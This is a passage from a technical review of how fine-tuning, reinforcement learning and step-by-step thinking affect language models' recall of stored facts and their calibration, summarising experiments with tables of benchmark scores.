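At the start, S is positive and I is negative, and both terms make the shift grow. Once the guesses are all blue, pushing further towards blue cannot help choose between blue answers, so S drops to about zero. When the identifying parts begin to point to the right answers, I becomes positive and the shift shrinks. Without normalisation, the equation reduces to α × S, which has no term to reverse the shift, and in the simulations the red facts never came back.

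The equation assumes that all the new hidden states have the same shift and that their identifying parts have the same length. A fuller version without these assumptions matched the measured shift to within 1 per cent of its range.

The slow erosion comes instead from new facts whose keys happen to resemble the unique part of an old state. Each of these facts also shifts the old state slightly, and nothing reverses the shift. When the associative memory got a red fact wrong, it gave the answer of the most similar new fact twice as often as that of a randomly chosen new fact. Kaplan and colleagues measured much the same interference.

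Blocking the common shift throughout training prevented the collapse but did not stop the erosion. After 5,000 steps, the network recalled 45 per cent of the old facts with the block and 51 per cent without it. A method that prevents the sudden drop in a model's scores may therefore not reduce the number of facts it loses in the long run.

### Removing the shift

If the common shift causes the collapse, removing it should restore recall. In the trained Transformer, Palit and colleagues recorded how much the score of every possible answer had changed since fine-tuning began. They averaged these changes over all red facts about the same attribute and subtracted the average from each fact's scores. At the lowest point of the collapse, this raised recall from 53 to 99 per cent. In the version without MLP layers, the subtraction also removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. The method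 is more useful for diagnosis than as a remedy, because the experimenter must already know which facts to average over.

A pretrained language model is a harder case, since nobody arranged its facts into halves. Palit and colleagues tracked 422 well-known facts in OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, which initially recalled 87 per cent of them. They then fine-tuned the model on documents about invented people or, in separate runs, on documents naming the makers of obscure real products. None of the new answers began with the same token as an answer to an old fact.

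The old facts appear in many different wordings, so there was no single average to subtract, and the researchers edited the weights instead. The change that fine-tuning makes to a weight matrix is a sum of simple components, each mapping one input direction to one output direction. The researchers removed the largest component from the change in each of 112 matrices, which typically accounted for about 15 per cent of that matrix's change, measured by squared size.

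| New facts | Step | Old facts recalled | Old facts after the edit | New facts recalled | New facts after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

Removing a random component of the same size did not affect recall of the old facts. By step 400, training on invented people had lowered recall by 49 points, and the edit restored 32 of them. Training on products had lowered it by 32 points, and the edit restored 24. Some of the remaining loss is probably erosion, but some may be a shift that the largest component does not fully capture. In the Transformer without MLP layers, the same edit raised recall only from 12 to 57 per cent, although subtracting the shift had reversed the whole collapse in that model.

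The edit also lowered recall of the new facts, so it might just have undone some of the training. Palit and colleagues checked this by comparing the edited model with the unedited model at an earlier point in training, when it recalled equally many new facts. In the product run, when both recalled 34 per cent of the new facts, the edited model recalled 88 per cent of the old ones and the unedited model 73 per cent. The unedited model did not match the edited model on both old and new facts at any point in the training run.

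Only the model trained on invented people regained old facts by itself as training continued. With products, recall kept falling even after the model had learned every new fact. Palit and colleagues suggest that a product's name hints at its maker, as a car's name hints at a carmaker, so the common direction stays useful and training never removes it. The two sets of facts also differ in other ways, and the experiment used a single small model. Still, the product run shows that a steady fall in test scores can look like erasure even when the model still holds most of the facts it fails to recall.

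Recall also rose briefly at the start of both runs, from 87 to about 93 per cent. Before fine-tuning, the model got 54 of the 422 facts wrong. For 47 of these, it already ranked the right answer above the other possible answers, but ranked some continuation that was not an answer higher still. Every fact it began to recall was among those 47. A training stage can therefore raise a factual score without adding any facts, which may be why Olmo 3's PopQA scores rose after preference training.

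### Facts written one at a time

Another experiment found similar signs that facts survive. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught Qwen3 models twenty invented facts one after another, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it gets cold enough. At the end, the model could answer only 1 per cent of the questions about earlier facts if each fact had been taught by repeating one statement, but 46 per cent if each had been taught with 24 varied examples.

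Retention depended on how the later facts were taught. In a further test with ten later facts, teaching them through varied examples instead of repeated statements raised recall of an earlier fact by about 38 points. Changing how the earlier fact was taught made no clear difference. This fits poorly with the view that weakly stored facts are lost first, although repetition also changes the weights more, which could explain part of the gap.

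After training on the twenty repeated-statement facts, the model failed every question about an earlier fact in 54 cases across three runs. In these cases, it still assigned the original statement a raised probability, retaining a median of 69 per cent of the initial increase in log-probability. More than two-thirds of the wrong answers gave the newest fact instead. This resembles the pull towards new answers that Palit and colleagues describe, but it is weaker evidence than a recovered answer would be. O'Neill and colleagues call their reading indirect because they did not show that the model could be made to produce the forgotten facts again.

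### How far this reaches reasoning training

Palit and colleagues trained models on new facts, as did O'Neill and colleagues. Worked solutions differ from lists of birthplaces, but they could plausibly produce a common shift because they are full of numbers, symbols and connecting phrases. A general push towards such tokens would stay useful throughout training, like the push in the product run. Nobody has measured a shift of this kind in a reasoning model. The theory applies less directly to reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own attempts, because its equations assume that training supplies the right answer. Still, Olmo 3's PopQA scores dropped early and then nearly levelled off, which would fit a lasting shift if the model was not simply declining more questions.

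Zheng and colleagues came closer to reasoning training when they fine-tuned three instruct models for one pass on MetaMathQA, a collection of mathematics problems with worked solutions, and separately on programming examples. These are the percentages correct on TriviaQA:

| Model | Before | After mathematics | After mathematics, lowest layer frozen | After programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 64.8 | 61.8 | 62.6 | 64.9 |
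| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.9 | 56.8 | 58.1 | 58.0 |
| Ministral-8B | 61.1 | 45.9 | 53.8 | 60.2 |

Mathematics cost one model 15 points, another three, and the third nothing. Freezing a single layer halved the largest loss.

Mathematics training at four times the learning rate lowered the Llama model's TriviaQA score to 28.9 per cent and its score on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, from 84.3 to 8.8 per cent. Random guessing would score about 50 per cent on BoolQ, so a lack of knowledge cannot explain the model's score there. The model must often have failed to give an answer that the grader could accept, which probably also explains part of the TriviaQA loss. Palit and colleagues likewise found that higher learning rates make the collapse worse. Zheng and colleagues did not run their recovery test on these models, so how much of the knowledge survived is unknown.

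Other work has reversed losses connected with reasoning training, though not losses of stored facts. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs*, found that fine-tuning on worked reasoning damaged some models' ability to find information in a very long prompt. One model's score on such a test fell from 67.2 to 9.4 per cent. They traced the damage to the query and key weights, which control where the model attends. Repairing those weights restored much of the ability without further training.

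Factual recall may need a different repair. In the Transformer without MLP layers, Palit and colleagues found that the query and key weights accounted for only 11 per cent of the common shift, while the weights that write content accounted for 84 per cent.

*Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) reports that models trained on repeated reasoning solutions lost mathematical ability in a later training stage, then regained it after training on format alone. This shows that a loss of reasoning ability can be reversible, but not whether the same is true of lost factual recall.

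### The same tests on a reasoning model

Zheng and colleagues' recovery test would be the simplest to repeat. Researchers would list the questions that a model could no longer answer after reasoning training, briefly fine-tune the reasoning model on half of them, and test it on the rest. The two halves would have to cover unrelated subjects, so that training on one could not teach the model the answers to the other. Researchers would also have to test the model on similar questions it could never answer, because if it now answered those too, the recovered answers might be lucky guesses. If only the lost answers came back, reasoning training had mainly blocked access to the facts. If they did not come back, erasure would become more likely, though rewording the questions or comparing the model's internal representations before and after reasoning training might still reveal the facts.

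To subtract the common shift, the researchers would need questions of one type, such as birthplaces, in identical wording. They would also have to control for the thinking, because a reasoning model usually writes many tokens before its answer, and those tokens change the hidden state from which it answers. They could give both versions of the model the same short opening and compare scores where the answer should begin. This would separate the effect of the changed weights from the effect of the longer text.

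Editing the weights is more complicated after reinforcement learning. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) took only the largest component of the change reinforcement learning had made to each weight matrix, scaled it up to the size of the whole change, and added it to the base model. The resulting model had, on average, 99 per cent of the trained model's reasoning performance. Supervised fine-tuning and distillation spread their gains over many more components.

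Removing the largest component could therefore remove much of the reasoning, and any recovery of facts might show only that undoing the training undoes its effects. A fair test would compare the edited model with an earlier version of the same model that had an equal mathematics score, just as Palit and colleagues compared models with equal recall of new facts. It would also be informative to make the opposite edit and keep only the largest component. If the resulting model reasoned as well as the fully trained one and recalled facts as well as the base model, the factual losses would lie in the rest of the change, and developers could in principle remove them without giving up the reasoning.

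## The view that reasoning training makes stored facts easier to recall

If a model can store a fact without being able to produce it, further training could improve recall as well as damage it. The most optimistic view is that a model that has learned to solve problems step by step can also work its way to a fact it could not recall immediately. Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) make the broadest case for this view in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*. They compared eight instruct models with their reasoning counterparts and found that the reasoning models usually recalled more.

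### Eight pairs of models

The comparison used three tests. The first was 5,000 random questions from PopQA. The second was 94 multiple-choice questions about what codes in the International Patent Classification stand for. The third, MedConceptsQA, consists of questions about what medical codes for diagnoses, procedures and drugs stand for. Each model answered every question three times, and its most frequent answer counted.

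Zhang and colleagues also varied the prompt. A direct prompt asked for the answer alone, and a second prompt asked for an explanation as well. A *structured* prompt told the model to recall where a code sits in its classification before choosing an answer or, on PopQA, to identify the kind of fact and recall what bears on it. These are the percentages correct, with the instruct model first and the reasoning model second:

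| Pair | PopQA, direct | Patent codes, direct | Medical codes, direct | Medical codes, structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 25.2 / 38.6 | 30.0 / 35.0 | 37.9 / 48.2 | 46.9 / 50.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.5 / 23.7 | 26.6 / 29.8 | 33.8 / 40.0 | 40.6 / 42.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 23.1 / 28.8 | 30.9 / 42.6 | 39.8 / 49.8 | 48.9 / 47.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 42.9 / 49.4 | 37.2 / 45.7 | 54.2 / 64.1 | 63.1 / 58.0 |
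| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 43.0 / 51.3 | 41.5 / 63.8 | 54.1 / 77.8 | 71.7 / 79.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 42.9 / 42.9 | 46.8 / 47.9 | 52.6 / 79.4 | 78.5 / 77.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | 50.7 / 58.0 | 51.1 / 57.5 | 59.5 / 83.4 | 75.0 / 83.0 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 50.7 / 59.7 | 52.1 / 57.4 | 69.9 / 90.5 | 87.5 / 91.1 |

Medical codes can be recalled step by step because their digits follow a hierarchy. In ICD-9-CM, code 57.95 stands for replacing an indwelling urinary catheter. Asked directly, DeepSeek-V3 chose a procedure that relieves pressure in the eye. R1 first recalled that the code's chapter covers the urinary system, then that 57.9 covers other operations on the bladder, and then identified the catheter replacement. With the structured prompt, which called for starting with the code's category, V3 also recalled that the code concerned the bladder and answered correctly. Across the whole medical test, this prompt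 cut R1's lead over V3 from 23.7 points to 7.5.

The prompt contained no medical facts, so V3 must already have stored much of what it failed to use. But it may not have stored the exact meaning of each code. The other options in the catheter question concerned an eye, a joint and the heart, so a model could choose correctly knowing only that 57 means the bladder. The patent questions mostly prevent this, because their wrong options come from neighbouring branches of the classification. Five of the eight pairs differed by about six questions or fewer on the patent questions.

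Direct prompts also exaggerate the difference between the models, because they restrict an instruct model to writing only the answer while a reasoning model still reasons first. When both could write out an explanation, R1's lead fell to 15.8 points on medical codes and from 8.3 to 5.2 points on PopQA. The structured prompt can understate the difference, because it can lower a reasoning model's score. Under that prompt, the larger Qwen3 reasoning model dropped from 64.1 to 58.0 per cent on medical codes, which accounts for much of the apparent narrowing of the gap between it and its instruct counterpart.

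To test whether the advantage grows with the number of steps, Zhang and colleagues gave V3 and R1 two patent codes and asked for the nearest heading that covers both. For A47L 5/24 and A47L 5/30, the answer is A47L 5/22, which is one step above the first code and two above the second. They scored each model from 0 to 1 on how well it reproduced the path. At two steps in total, V3 scored 0.865 and R1 scored 0.725. R1 scored higher at four or more steps, with a lead of 0.107 at six.

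Each depth had only 20 questions, but a second classification with 100 questions per depth showed the same reversal. Reasoning helped with long paths and hurt with short ones, so it did not improve access to everything the models stored.

### Thinking switched on and off

Two models in a pair can differ in many ways, but some models can answer with or without thinking, using the same weights. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied three such models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. They asked 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected subset of SimpleQA, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which asks things like who wrote a given book. Almost all the questions require a single fact and no deduction.

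They measured recall with *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is right. If a model answers a question n times and c of the answers are right, the estimate for that question is:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the chance that all k chosen answers are wrong. The score for a test is the average over its questions. If 5 of 100 answers are right, pass@1 is 5 per cent and pass@10 is about 42 per cent. A low pass@1 with a high pass@100 means the model can produce the answer but rarely does.

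Thinking raised pass@k for all three models on both tests, and the gap over direct answering often widened as k grew. On SimpleQA-Verified, thinking nearly doubled Qwen3-32B's score at some values of k. The widening gap means that thinking must also have brought out answers that direct attempts almost never reached. If it had only made likely answers more likely, the gap should have narrowed, because a hundred direct attempts would have found the same answers. Questions labelled as needing several steps did not benefit more than simple ones, so breaking a question into parts cannot be the main reason thinking helps.

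### Filler text and related facts

Gekhman and colleagues then tested what thinking contributes, using Gemini 2.5 Flash. They replaced each stretch of thinking with "Let me think." repeated to the same length and had the model answer again. Accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified rose from 0.206 without thinking to 0.262 with filler, and on EntityQuestions from 0.457 to 0.554. A single "Let me think." helped less, so only part of the benefit could have come from switching to thinking mode.

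The filler holds no information, but the model processes each filler token through all its layers, and later tokens can draw on the results of this extra computation. For example, when asked what year the National Inventors Hall of Fame inducted Mary Engle Pennington, the model wrongly answered 2019 without thinking. It was also wrong with one line of filler, but with long filler it correctly answered 2018. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit grew with the amount of filler up to about 2,000 tokens and declined from about 4,000.

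With real thinking, the model scored 27.9 per cent on nearly the same SimpleQA-Verified questions and 56.9 per cent on EntityQuestions. Filler therefore accounts for most of the gain in single-answer accuracy. The gap between filler and real thinking widened when the model had many attempts, which suggests that the content of the thinking matters most for the facts that are hardest to recall.

That content is mostly facts related to the question. Gekhman and colleagues propose that recalling these facts makes the answer easier to recall, an effect they call *factual priming*. They extracted the facts from each stretch of thinking, removed any that repeated the question or revealed the answer, and gave the rest to the model with thinking switched off. This short list recovered most of the improvement in pass@k, while filler of the same length recovered much less.

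For example, the model could not name the tenth king of Nepal without thinking. It correctly named Birendra when given the related facts from its own thinking, which listed the earlier kings, but named the seventh king when given filler text instead. A list of nine kings narrows the choice for the tenth, so this case involves elimination as well as priming. The filter also let through facts that mentioned the answer without linking it to the question. When the researchers removed every mention of the answer, the benefit shrank but did not disappear.

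### False facts along the way

The facts a model primes itself with may be false. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the factual claims from 100 stretches of thinking per question and had Gemini 2.5 Flash check each claim with a web search. They called a stretch clean if every claim in it was correct and hallucinated if at least one was false.

| Test | Right answers after clean thinking | Right answers after hallucinated thinking |
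|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

Much of this difference could come from how hard the questions are, because a model that knows little about a subject will make more mistakes in both its thinking and its answer. To control for this, the researchers compared clean and hallucinated thinking about the same question. They plotted the share of right answers after hallucinated thinking against the share after clean thinking and fitted a line, which had a slope of 0.84 on SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions. They argue that the slope would be 1 if false facts made no difference.

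But chance alone would also flatten the line. Some of the shares are calculated from only ten answers, and random error in the horizontal-axis values pulls the fitted slope below 1 even when the true slope is 1.

A simulation in the same work gives better evidence. Gekhman and colleagues calculated how accurate the model would be if it kept only certain stretches of thinking for each question. Keeping those that stated some facts raised accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified from 27.9 to 30.2 per cent, and keeping only those whose facts were all correct raised it to 31.3. On EntityQuestions the figures were 56.9, 58.4 and 59.8. Since the questions are the same each time, their difficulty cannot explain the rise. False intermediate facts seem to go with more false answers, but the association is much weaker than the pooled figures suggest. It may not be causal, since a single gap in the model's knowledge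 could produce both errors.

Thinking can also spoil an answer the model would otherwise have got right. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, compared Qwen3 models with and without thinking on each TriviaQA question:

| Model | Wrong without thinking, right with it | Right without thinking, wrong with it |
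|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 12.3% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.2% | 5.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 10.5% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 10.2% | 6.3% |

Some of these changes are due to chance, because the models sample their answers. In other cases, thinking introduced errors. For example, a model correctly answered without thinking that Australia administers Christmas Island, but with thinking it confused the island with British territories and answered the United Kingdom. Across six factual tests, thinking raised the 8B model's average accuracy by only 1.9 points, from 25.7 to 27.6 per cent.

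Wang and colleagues reduced this damage by changing which answers are compared during reinforcement learning. For each question, the model wrote six answers with thinking and two without, and the method graded all eight against one another. If the answers with thinking did worse than the direct ones, they got a lower advantage. After this training, the 8B model averaged 29.6 per cent with thinking, compared with 27.9 per cent after ordinary reinforcement learning on the same questions.

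Longer thinking brings little further benefit. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, varied how long 14 reasoning models thought. OpenAI's o4-mini, for instance, used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, but its accuracy barely changed. They also argue that a fixed model cannot gain new information about an answer by thinking.

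That argument is sound, but it shows only that a model can't recall more than its weights contain. A model that answers immediately can fail to recall some of the facts it has stored, and switching thinking on helps it recall more of them. Zhao and colleagues accept that thinking can beat answering directly.

### Reinforcement learning on factual questions

Thinking helps a model that already knows how to think. Whether training can improve recall is a separate question, and Zhang and colleagues designed an experiment to answer it without teaching the model any of the facts in the test. They counted how often the subject and answer of each PopQA question appear close together in Dolma, a public collection of pretraining text. They then selected two sets of questions that Qwen3-8B had got wrong in three attempts:

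- The 731 training questions had subjects and answers that never appear together in Dolma, so the model had probably never seen these facts.
- The 208 test questions had subjects and answers that appear together more than 100 times, so the model had probably seen these facts often.

The training questions were about directors, screenwriters, producers, authors and genres. The test questions were about composers, parents, capitals and other relations, so the training could not supply their answers. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the test questions from 0 to 10.1 per cent, while SFT on the same training questions raised it only to 0.96 per cent. With the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, accuracy was 7.05 per cent after reinforcement learning and 0.64 per cent after SFT.

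They trained Qwen3-8B in six ways to find out which part of reinforcement learning mattered. *Rejection-sampling fine-tuning* has the model answer each question several times, then trains it on its correct answers. GRPO, the method DeepSeek used, also lowers the probability of answers that score below the average for that question.

| Training | Source of the answers | Test questions right |
|---|---|---|
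| SFT | Supplied from outside | 0.96% |
| Rejection sampling | The original model, once | 2.40% |
| Rejection sampling | The current model, for every batch | 9.62% |
| GRPO | The original model, once | 3.37% |
| GRPO | The latest model, once per pass through the data | 7.69% |
| GRPO | The current model, before every update | 10.1% |

Most of the improvement came from training on fresh answers sampled from the current model. The model's own answers helped little if they were sampled before training, and lowering the probability of wrong answers added almost nothing once the answers were fresh. A model that keeps sampling after each update can find a better way to recall something, be rewarded for it, and build on it, which isn't possible with a fixed set of answers.

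The experiment has several weak points. The model started at zero only because the researchers chose questions it had failed, and failing a question three times does not show that the model could never recall the answer. Its improvement to 10.1 per cent amounts to only 21 right answers out of 208. Dolma is only a stand-in for Qwen's own pretraining text. The researchers chose the learning rate that suited reinforcement learning and used it for SFT too, which may have put SFT at a disadvantage. The reward counted a response as right if an accepted answer appeared anywhere in it, so training may have encouraged the model to name several candidates.

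Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, by reinforcement learning on TriviaQA. The share of answers that exactly matched the key rose from 36.5 to 63.6 per cent. Much of this gain came from how answers were presented, because the original model often wrapped a right answer in a longer sentence. When a second model first extracted a single answer from each response, the share rose from 60.1 to 70.0 per cent, so about ten of the 27 points reflect better answers.

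The improvement carried over only partly to other tests. On the same extracted measure, scores rose from 30.7 to 34.9 per cent on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, and from 25.5 to 27.6 on HotpotQA, whose questions combine several facts. The SimpleQA score rose from 3.5 to 4.1, which could be due to chance. Training by imitating the original model's correct reasoning gave lower scores, 63.8 on TriviaQA and 31.5 on Natural Questions, which agrees with the finding that fresh samples matter.

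The trained model's thinking was slightly longer, at 107 tokens on average instead of 94, but Ma and Hewitt saw no sign that it was better reasoned. When asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model produced thinking that mentioned Rabindranath Tagore and ended with an invented "Abdul Hamid". The trained model's thinking contained only "Rudyard Kipling", which it gave as its answer. The right name had become more likely to come first, without the model going through related facts as the idea of navigating a hierarchy would suggest.

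### Answers moved up from the tail

If training mainly makes right answers more likely, it should help even a model that writes no reasoning. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, trained three instruct models to answer factual questions directly and rewarded only right answers. They removed every test question that asked for a fact in the training set. These are the percentages correct before and after reinforcement learning:

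| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5 / 69.9 | 30.2 / 46.4 | 23.5 / 31.4 | 5.4 / 4.7 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 54.9 / 65.9 | 22.8 / 36.9 | 21.1 / 27.5 | 3.6 / 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.4 / 59.9 | 21.4 / 34.1 | 17.0 / 22.3 | 4.2 / 3.9 |

Reinforcement learning can improve recall without long reasoning. It failed to do so only on SimpleQA, where the models were right so rarely that training had few correct answers to reward.

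Yang and colleagues also sampled 128 answers to each question before training. When 9 to 16 of those answers were right but the model's top answer was wrong, training corrected the top answer about 52 per cent of the time. When none of the 128 was right, training corrected the top answer for 6 to 13 per cent of questions. That range is close to the 10.1 per cent in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, which also tested questions the model had failed.

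After training, the model did as well in one or two attempts as it had in 16 or 32 before. But the trained and untrained models scored similarly when each had 256 attempts. By contrast, when thinking is turned on, the gap in pass@k often widens as the number of attempts grows. Reinforcement learning on direct answers mostly raised the probability of answers that the model already gave occasionally, whereas thinking also produced some that it almost never gave.

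The experiments disagree about whether penalising wrong answers helps. Yang and colleagues also tried training models to imitate fresh correct answers, which worked much less well than GRPO. On Natural Questions, Llama scored 36.7 per cent with imitation and 46.4 per cent with GRPO. Zhang and colleagues found that the two methods performed equally well, but with 208 test questions, their estimate of the difference could be off by more than four points in either direction. They can be confident that fresh samples matter, but less confident that penalising wrong answers makes no difference.

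### Why distilled models lag

The importance of a model's own attempts could explain why distillation does less for recall. A distilled student copies finished reasoning from its teacher and never finds out which of its own attempts would have worked. Zhang and colleagues compared four versions of Qwen2.5-32B on medical codes, including one that had learned from R1's outputs:

| Version | Direct | With explanation | Structured |
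|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 22.1% | 33.2% | 40.4% |
| Distilled | 37.5% | 38.0% | 44.7% |
| Instruct | 37.9% | 47.5% | 46.9% |
| Reasoning | 48.2% | 51.3% | 50.5% |

The researchers read 40 of the distilled model's wrong answers. In 80 per cent of them, the model wrote phrases such as "Wait" but never gave up its first guess. In the rest, it moved back and forth between options and settled on a wrong one. It also tended to stop at a code's first digits, where R1 would continue from 81 to 81.3 to 81.36. They conclude that the distilled model had picked up the language of self-correction without the ability to revise its answers.

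That is plausible, but they did not examine a matching set of the reasoning model's wrong answers, which might be just as persistent. The distilled model is also about a twentieth of R1's size and may not store the intermediate facts that R1's method relies on. The results also differ between tests. On PopQA, the distilled model scored 33.2 per cent, above the instruct model but below the reasoning model's 38.6 per cent.

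Zhang and colleagues looked inside the same models for signs that training had changed access and not storage. They gave each version 100 medical procedure codes, once as questions and once as statements that included the right description. At each of the 64 layers, they compared the model's internal state with the base model's by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The averages were:

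| Version | Questions | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct | 0.966 | 0.976 |
| Reasoning | 0.950 | 0.961 |
| Distilled | 0.808 | 0.892 |

The models' representations of statements stayed closer to the base model's than their representations of questions did. The researchers infer that training changed how the models process questions and left their stored facts intact, but the measurements do not support a conclusion that strong. A statement such as "code 87.15 is contrast radiogram of sinus" already contains the answer, so a model can represent it without having stored the fact. The difference between questions and statements is also about 0.01 in both the instruct and the reasoning model, so it cannot explain why one model recalls more than the other.

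### From better recall to a claim about reasoning training

Reinforcement learning can clearly improve recall when it rewards factual answers. Every training experiment described above rewarded them, whereas reasoning training mostly rewards mathematics and code. Ma and Hewitt found a sign that such training gives models too little practice at recall. Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised factual accuracy by an average of 0.8 points across four reasoning models, but slightly lowered mathematical accuracy in three of them. The models apparently reasoned as well as they could on mathematics without the added instruction, but not on factual questions.

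The experiments that switch thinking on and off have a different limitation, because they do not test the model as it was before reasoning training. Suppose a model answers 50 per cent of questions correctly before that training, and afterwards answers 40 per cent without thinking and 48 per cent with it. Thinking adds eight points, but the model still recalls less than it did before training. Calderon and colleagues found that thinking recovers facts which frontier models cannot recall directly, but those models could also have recalled more before reasoning training. Only testing the same model before and after training, with and without thinking each time, could separate the effect of training from the effect of thinking.

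The eight released pairs do not fill this gap. Zhang and colleagues describe these comparisons as observational because a developer may train the two models on different data and in several different stages. R1's training included factual questions, for example, so its lead over V3 does not isolate the effect of learning to reason. At least two of the pairs, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V3.1, are each a single model with thinking switched off and on. With thinking on, DeepSeek-V3.1 gained 26.8 points on medical codes and nothing on PopQA, which suggests that the benefit of thinking depends heavily on whether the facts have a structure to work through.

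Reinforcement learning lowered the PopQA scores of both the Think and Instruct versions of Olmo 3 7B. The final Think model leads the final Instruct model by 9.6 points, but this lead grew mainly because the Instruct model lost more. Comparing only the released models can therefore be misleading, because the gap seems to show that reinforcement learning for reasoning improves recall of obscure facts.

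## The view that models lose their sense of how likely they are to be right

Another view is that reasoning training mainly harms a model's calibration. If so, the model should answer about as many closed-book questions correctly as it did before training, but its confidence should match its accuracy less closely. The main suspected cause is the RLVR reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is right.

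### How a correctness reward removes doubt

Suppose a model assigns probability 0.6 to answer A and 0.4 to answer B. Suppose also that these probabilities are accurate, so that on questions like this one A is right 60 per cent of the time. If the model answers A in a share s of its attempts and B in the rest, it earns on average:

average reward = 0.6 × s + 0.4 × (1 − s) = 0.4 + 0.2 × s

If the model answers in proportion to its probabilities (s = 0.6), its average reward is 0.52, while always answering A gives 0.6. Every increase in s raises the reward, so training pushes the model to answer A every time. Before training, someone who sampled 100 answers would have got A about 60 times, which matches its chance of being right. After training, they would get A 100 times and conclude that the model was certain, even though A is wrong in four cases out of ten.

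A KL penalty counteracts this push only if its weight is large. If the weight is β and the reference copy stays fixed, the best ratio of A answers to B answers is 1.5 × exp(0.2/β). With β at 0.1, the model would still answer A about 92 per cent of the time, and with DeepSeek's value of 0.001 it would almost never answer B.

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes the same tendency: maximising average reward can lead a model to put much of its probability on single outputs. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) offers a proof that the best policy puts all its probability on one correct response. This is slightly too strong, since any mixture of correct responses earns the same reward. Certainty about a right answer is also perfectly calibrated, so the result alone does not show overconfidence. But Ma and colleagues argue that a model trained to near-certainty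 on one question will be nearly certain on similar new questions, including those where the same answer is wrong.

### Why base models are calibrated over meanings

Pretraining has the opposite effect. It penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that came next. In the example, the average penalty is −0.6 × ln(s) − 0.4 × ln(1 − s). The penalty is lowest, at 0.67, when s = 0.6. It rises to 0.98 at s = 0.9 and grows without limit as s approaches 1.

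That argument covers a choice between two tokens. It is less obvious why a model should be calibrated on open questions, where the same answer can be worded in many ways. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested whether models are in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. They took the share of samples in the largest group as the model's confidence.

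Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining should already have corrected any miscalibration that is easy to correct. Suppose that, on some set of questions, the largest group holds 70 per cent of the samples but is right on only 60 per cent of the questions. Giving slightly less probability to every wording in that group would then lower the model's pretraining loss. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower the loss. They have only partial proofs of the rest of the argument, that pretraining finds all the adjustments that are easy to learn.

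An adjustment is easy to learn only if the model can predict its own answer. A model writes one token at a time, so to make "a Paris-type answer" less likely, it must have an estimate of how probable such an answer is before it writes the first word. It does not need to estimate whether Paris is correct. Such a prediction is plausible for a question about a capital city but not for a long calculation, where the model reaches its answer only by working through the steps.

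More than 650 evaluations on two mathematical and two factual tests supported this. Nearly all the base models, including those with under a billion weights, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and more accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. The researchers also tested the mechanism directly on grade-school mathematics by training a small add-on to predict the spread of a model's answers from the question alone. Models that learned this easily were also the well-calibrated ones.

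### Two ways to break it

Instruction training often ends with a stage that rewards preferred responses and no longer minimises the pretraining loss. Many of the instruct models were miscalibrated, usually towards overconfidence. Nakkiran and colleagues helped locate the cause by comparing two models built from the Mistral-7B base model, one trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and the other with SFT followed by direct preference optimisation. The SFT model stayed fairly close to the base model's calibration, while the preference-trained model was much worse calibrated. This fits the theory, because SFT uses the same kind of loss as pretraining. However, imitation training does not always preserve calibration, since expected calibration error (ECE) rose in both of the imitation-trained models that Yao and colleagues measured.

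Step-by-step reasoning causes a different failure. Base models became *under*confident when they wrote out their steps on mathematics problems. Of 50 attempts at a problem, perhaps 30 would reach the right answer, while the other 20 would reach various wrong ones. In such cases the most common answer was almost always right, even though only 60 per cent of the attempts gave it.

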